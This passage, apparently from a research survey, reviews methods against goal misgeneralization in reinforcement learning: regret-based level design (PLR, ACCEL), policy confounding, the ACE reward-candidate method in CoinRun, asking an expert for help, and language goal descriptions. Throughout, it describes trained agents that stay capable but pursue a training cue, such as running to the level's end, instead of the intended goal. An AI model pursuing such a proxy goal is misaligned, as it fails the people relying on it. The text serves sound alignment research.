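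Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and that the best possible return in every level is 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner gets 0 in the distinguishing levels and 1 in the rest, so it averages 0.99 in training. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop at this one. This policy would get 0 in every later level if all of them were distinguishing.

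Their Theorem 1 generalizes the example. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and that training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may be one that pursues the cue everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing in ordinary levels, and its losses in distinguishing levels lower its average return by at most $\alpha$. If a share $\beta$ of later levels is distinguishing, the policy's return across those later levels can fall short of the best by more than $\beta C$. The theorem doesn't model the agent's inductive bias, so it shows only that training may produce this policy.

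Theorem 2 concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret. An adversary, which is a program that selects training levels, looks for those where the current policy has the highest regret. The agent trains to make this worst case as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended reward. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only distinguishing levels, where its regret is 1. A policy with a worst-case regret of at most 0.01 must get a return of at least 0.99 in every level, so it must find the cheese wherever the cheese is.

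The proof uses the fact that a policy that sees the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level and in any later mixture of levels. This guarantee holds regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in the original training set. It is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant, because some regret is then unavoidable, or if the adversary is imperfect.

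Training for the worst-case return instead of the worst-case regret does not work. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns 0, so an adversary that minimizes return will select such levels even though the agent can learn nothing from them. The regret in these levels is also 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues minimized return in the corner maze, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the adversary's selection for most training mixtures. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

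### Selecting and editing levels by regret

The experiments used three games on a 13 × 13 grid, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
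| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents remained capable but pursued the cue. Longer training helped only slightly. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

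The threshold also depended on how the agent's observations encoded the objects. In the dish game, they marked the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had a single channel, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods of unsupervised environment design, in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent. Prioritized level replay (PLR) samples levels from the usual generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores those with the highest regret in a buffer, and trains the agent only on levels from that buffer. ACCEL does the same but also makes 12 small random edits to levels that the agent has trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could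 not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the buffer.

If such a method raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 30%, ignoring the cheese in the earlier example lowers the average reward by 0.3 instead of 0.01. In the corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1% of generated levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with an exact measure of regret was highly robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Some regret-trained agents still failed when the cheese was in particular places. Regret-based training in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes per run instead of 40, because estimating regret requires extra play.

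#### When the regret estimate is wrong

Regret is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute that return exactly in their small games, although the keys game required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Their more practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. This estimate can be too low when the agent has never reached the intended goal. For example, if the best possible return is 1, the agent averages 0.2, and its best attempt earned 0.3, the estimated regret is 0.1 while the true regret is 0.8.

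This happened in the keys game, which has few chests, so high returns in distinguishing levels rarely occur by chance. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse there than ordinary training. Editing levels seems to have made this worse, because it let ACCEL make more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured.

#### When no training level is distinguishing

If the generator never produces a distinguishing level, neither PLR nor ACCEL with restricted edits can add any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a version of ACCEL whose last edit could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. This version prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator produced no distinguishing levels, and it filled the buffer with them under either measure of regret. The designer still had to let edits change the right feature. An editor for CoinRun that only moved obstacles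 would leave the coin at the end of every level.

The method therefore assumes that the designer can produce distinguishing levels, although nobody needs to identify the cue or recognize these levels in advance. It also assumes that the reward in these levels is correct, as does training on swapped transitions. If a learned reward model rewards the dishwashing robot for washing whenever the lamp is on, a robot that follows the lamp has no regret under that model in any kitchen, so regret cannot guide the adversary to kitchens with faulty lamps.

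Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare levels with high regret. That would help find these levels but not assign the right reward in them.

### Correlations that come from the agent's own habits

Some cues predict the correct goal only because of how the agent behaves. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. It earns 1 for the correct goal and loses 1 for the wrong one. The agent learns to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly.

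Suau and colleagues tested the agent with ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed it from one path onto the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the right goal. The goals had not changed, and the agent could have reached the same positions in the original maze.

Their definition compares what a representation $\Phi(s)$ predicts under the agent's policy with what it would predict if someone set its variables by hand. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

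$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \ne R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same difference appears in the prediction of the next state. For a trained agent, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If someone placed the agent there without regard to the signal, and both signals were equally likely, the average would be 0. A representation that keeps only the location misses this difference.

#### How exploration removes them

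An agent that sometimes takes the wrong path collects the evidence it needs to tell the goal from the cue. Suau and colleagues used the icy maze and two other small grids to compare PPO, which learns only from its current policy's behaviour, with DQN, which also learns from stored experience. PPO's return in the altered versions rose at first, then fell once the agent settled on a route. DQN's performance stayed optimal in both the original and altered versions when it could store 100,000 steps. In the icy maze, it did worse with a store of only 10,000 steps, which soon held little except its most recent, habitual behaviour. Keeping 10% of its actions random restored its performance even with the smaller store.

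Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the maze. It was not enough in a corridor where the agent collects a key near the start and opens a door at the far end. The agent always had the key by the time it approached the door, so it learned to infer from its location that it had the key. In the test, it started near the door without the key. Random steps during training probably seldom took it that far without the key, but starting some training episodes near the door would have put it in that situation directly. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and too much noise can change which policy is best.

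*Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up on how the advantage function affects learned representations, distinguishes policy confounding from the misleading correlations studied in imitation learning, which the learner does not help to create. The distinction also matters for goals, because an agent cannot always break the correlation through its own actions. The agent in the icy maze could have done so by walking somewhere else, but the agent in CoinRun has no way to move the coin.

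A task in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) has the same limitation. An agent has to visit several places in the right order, sometimes with a partner that knows the order, and it learns to follow the partner. In training, the agent can leave the partner and is penalized if it visits a wrong place, but it can never make the partner choose wrongly. The paper tests the agent with partners that move at random or in a very bad order, and counts the result as goal misgeneralization.

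### Learning several goals and asking which is meant

When the training data fit more than one goal, a program can learn several candidates. In the kitchen, it might learn one reward model based on dirt and another based on the lamp. If it then finds a picture of dirty dishes under an unlit lamp, the two models predict different rewards, and a person can say which is right. Diversification methods find such candidates by training several models on the same data and penalizing them for relying on the same features or for making related predictions on new, unlabelled data.

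*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the original game. Its algorithm, ACE, first learns from ordinary levels with rewards. It then collects images from 50 levels with moved coins, without seeing any rewards, and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponds to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person sees one high-scoring image for each function and chooses between the functions. The agent then trains for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

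The "prudent" version trains on the average of the two functions without asking the question. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 levels with random coin positions.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the improvement as more than fourfold because they measure it from the agent that only moves right. The ACE agent beat that baseline by 16.2 percentage points, and the ordinarily trained agent beat it by 3.6. Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's claim to have solved the problem is too strong. The comparison also leaves out an agent trained on the true reward with moved coins,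 which would show how many of the remaining failures come from a lack of skill.

ACE belongs to Aligned AI, the company where several of the researchers worked, and the paper does not explain how ACE produces its candidates. A person only had to choose once between two images, but this is enough only if the intended goal is one of the candidates. Averaging the candidates is a reasonable precaution when an agent can pursue both goals, but not when reaching one rules out the other. The method also needs unlabelled distinguishing levels, though it does not need rewards in them.

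Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, use a language model to analyse the agent's policy during training and suggest situations where the agent might fail. The agent then acts in those situations, and a reward model is trained on the language model's preferences. This could reveal a cue that the designer overlooked, but the language model has to suggest the right situation and judge the agent's behaviour in it correctly, and someone has to be able to create that situation.

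### Asking an expert in unfamiliar situations

An agent could also be trained as usual but ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one PPO agent on levels with the coin at the end and another, the "expert", on levels with the coin placed randomly. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could hand any step over to the expert. They compared methods by how much reward the agent earned for a given share of steps with help, without subtracting a penalty for asking.

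In the simplest methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities were uncertain, for example when the most likely action had an unusually low probability. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold using percentiles from ordinary levels. With all five of these methods, the agent earned more reward than an agent without help, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking that late could be useless in a task where passing the goal does irreversible harm.

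The next method tested was an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which learns what ordinary observations look like and flags those that differ. It worked slightly better than the uncertainty methods when given the raw screen, and better still when given the agent's internal features. Asking for help at random did about as well as the best of these methods and clearly better than the uncertainty methods. Random requests probably gave the expert control early enough to steer the agent to the coin.

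#### Why the agent didn't notice the moved coin

To see how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning in the test levels to train a separate policy to decide when to ask for help. Such a policy would not be available in practice, but it did far better than every other method. A version that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. A version that saw only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

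Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. That may be too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one. But the result suggests a drawback of representations that keep only what mattered for reward in training. An agent can do without the coin's position in ordinary CoinRun, but once the coin moves, a representation that discards its position also lacks the evidence that something has changed. A system that decides when to ask for help may therefore need the full observation, even if the policy acts on a smaller representation.

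Asking for help does not change the agent's goal either. Whenever the agent acts without the expert, it still heads for the end of the level.

#### A larger test with a price for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. The agent can hand control to the expert and take it back at any step, but it never interacts with the expert during training. Each step with help reduces the agent's reward by a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 over 100 steps, its average is 0.1 per step, so a fraction of one half subtracts 0.05 for each step of help, or 1 for 20 steps. If the fraction is 1, an agent that always leaves control to the expert earns about zero on average.

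No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random asking again did well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. A policy trained directly on the test tasks did much better than the practical methods in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the simple rules that the practical methods choose from, such as asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold.

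They also had to choose these thresholds without seeing the test tasks, so they trained a deliberately weakened agent on fewer levels and used the original agent as its expert. This usually gave a good indication of how a rule would perform, but CoinRun was one of the exceptions. Their version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels, so it tests agents that lack skill more than capable agents with the wrong goal. A capable agent with the wrong goal can be confident throughout, which makes rules based on confidence a poor fit for it.

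### Describing the goal in language

A designer can also tell the agent what the goal is. Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing goal misgeneralization with natural language interfaces* (2023, cited in Abdel Sadek et al.), gives agents written descriptions of their tasks to bias them towards the intended goal. This approach does not require a distinguishing level for that task, but the agent needs some way to learn what the words mean.

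If every CoinRun level came with the instruction "get the coin", an agent trained from scratch could ignore it without losing reward, because the instruction would never change. Adding the instruction "go to the wall" would not help, since both instructions lead to the same spot. The agent could learn the difference in other tasks, such as fetching gems, keys and coins from random places as instructed, and then follow instructions the same way in CoinRun. Whether it does so depends on its inductive bias, because going right still earns the full reward there.

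Pretraining on text can teach a policy the meanings in advance, but the policy may not use them, as with the robot policies that followed the camera's viewpoint instead of their instructions. Li and colleagues' 2026 experiment with cheese preferences is more encouraging because it suggests that a written explanation can affect which goal a model learns when several fit the same examples. However, their chat models learned from supervised examples rather than reward.
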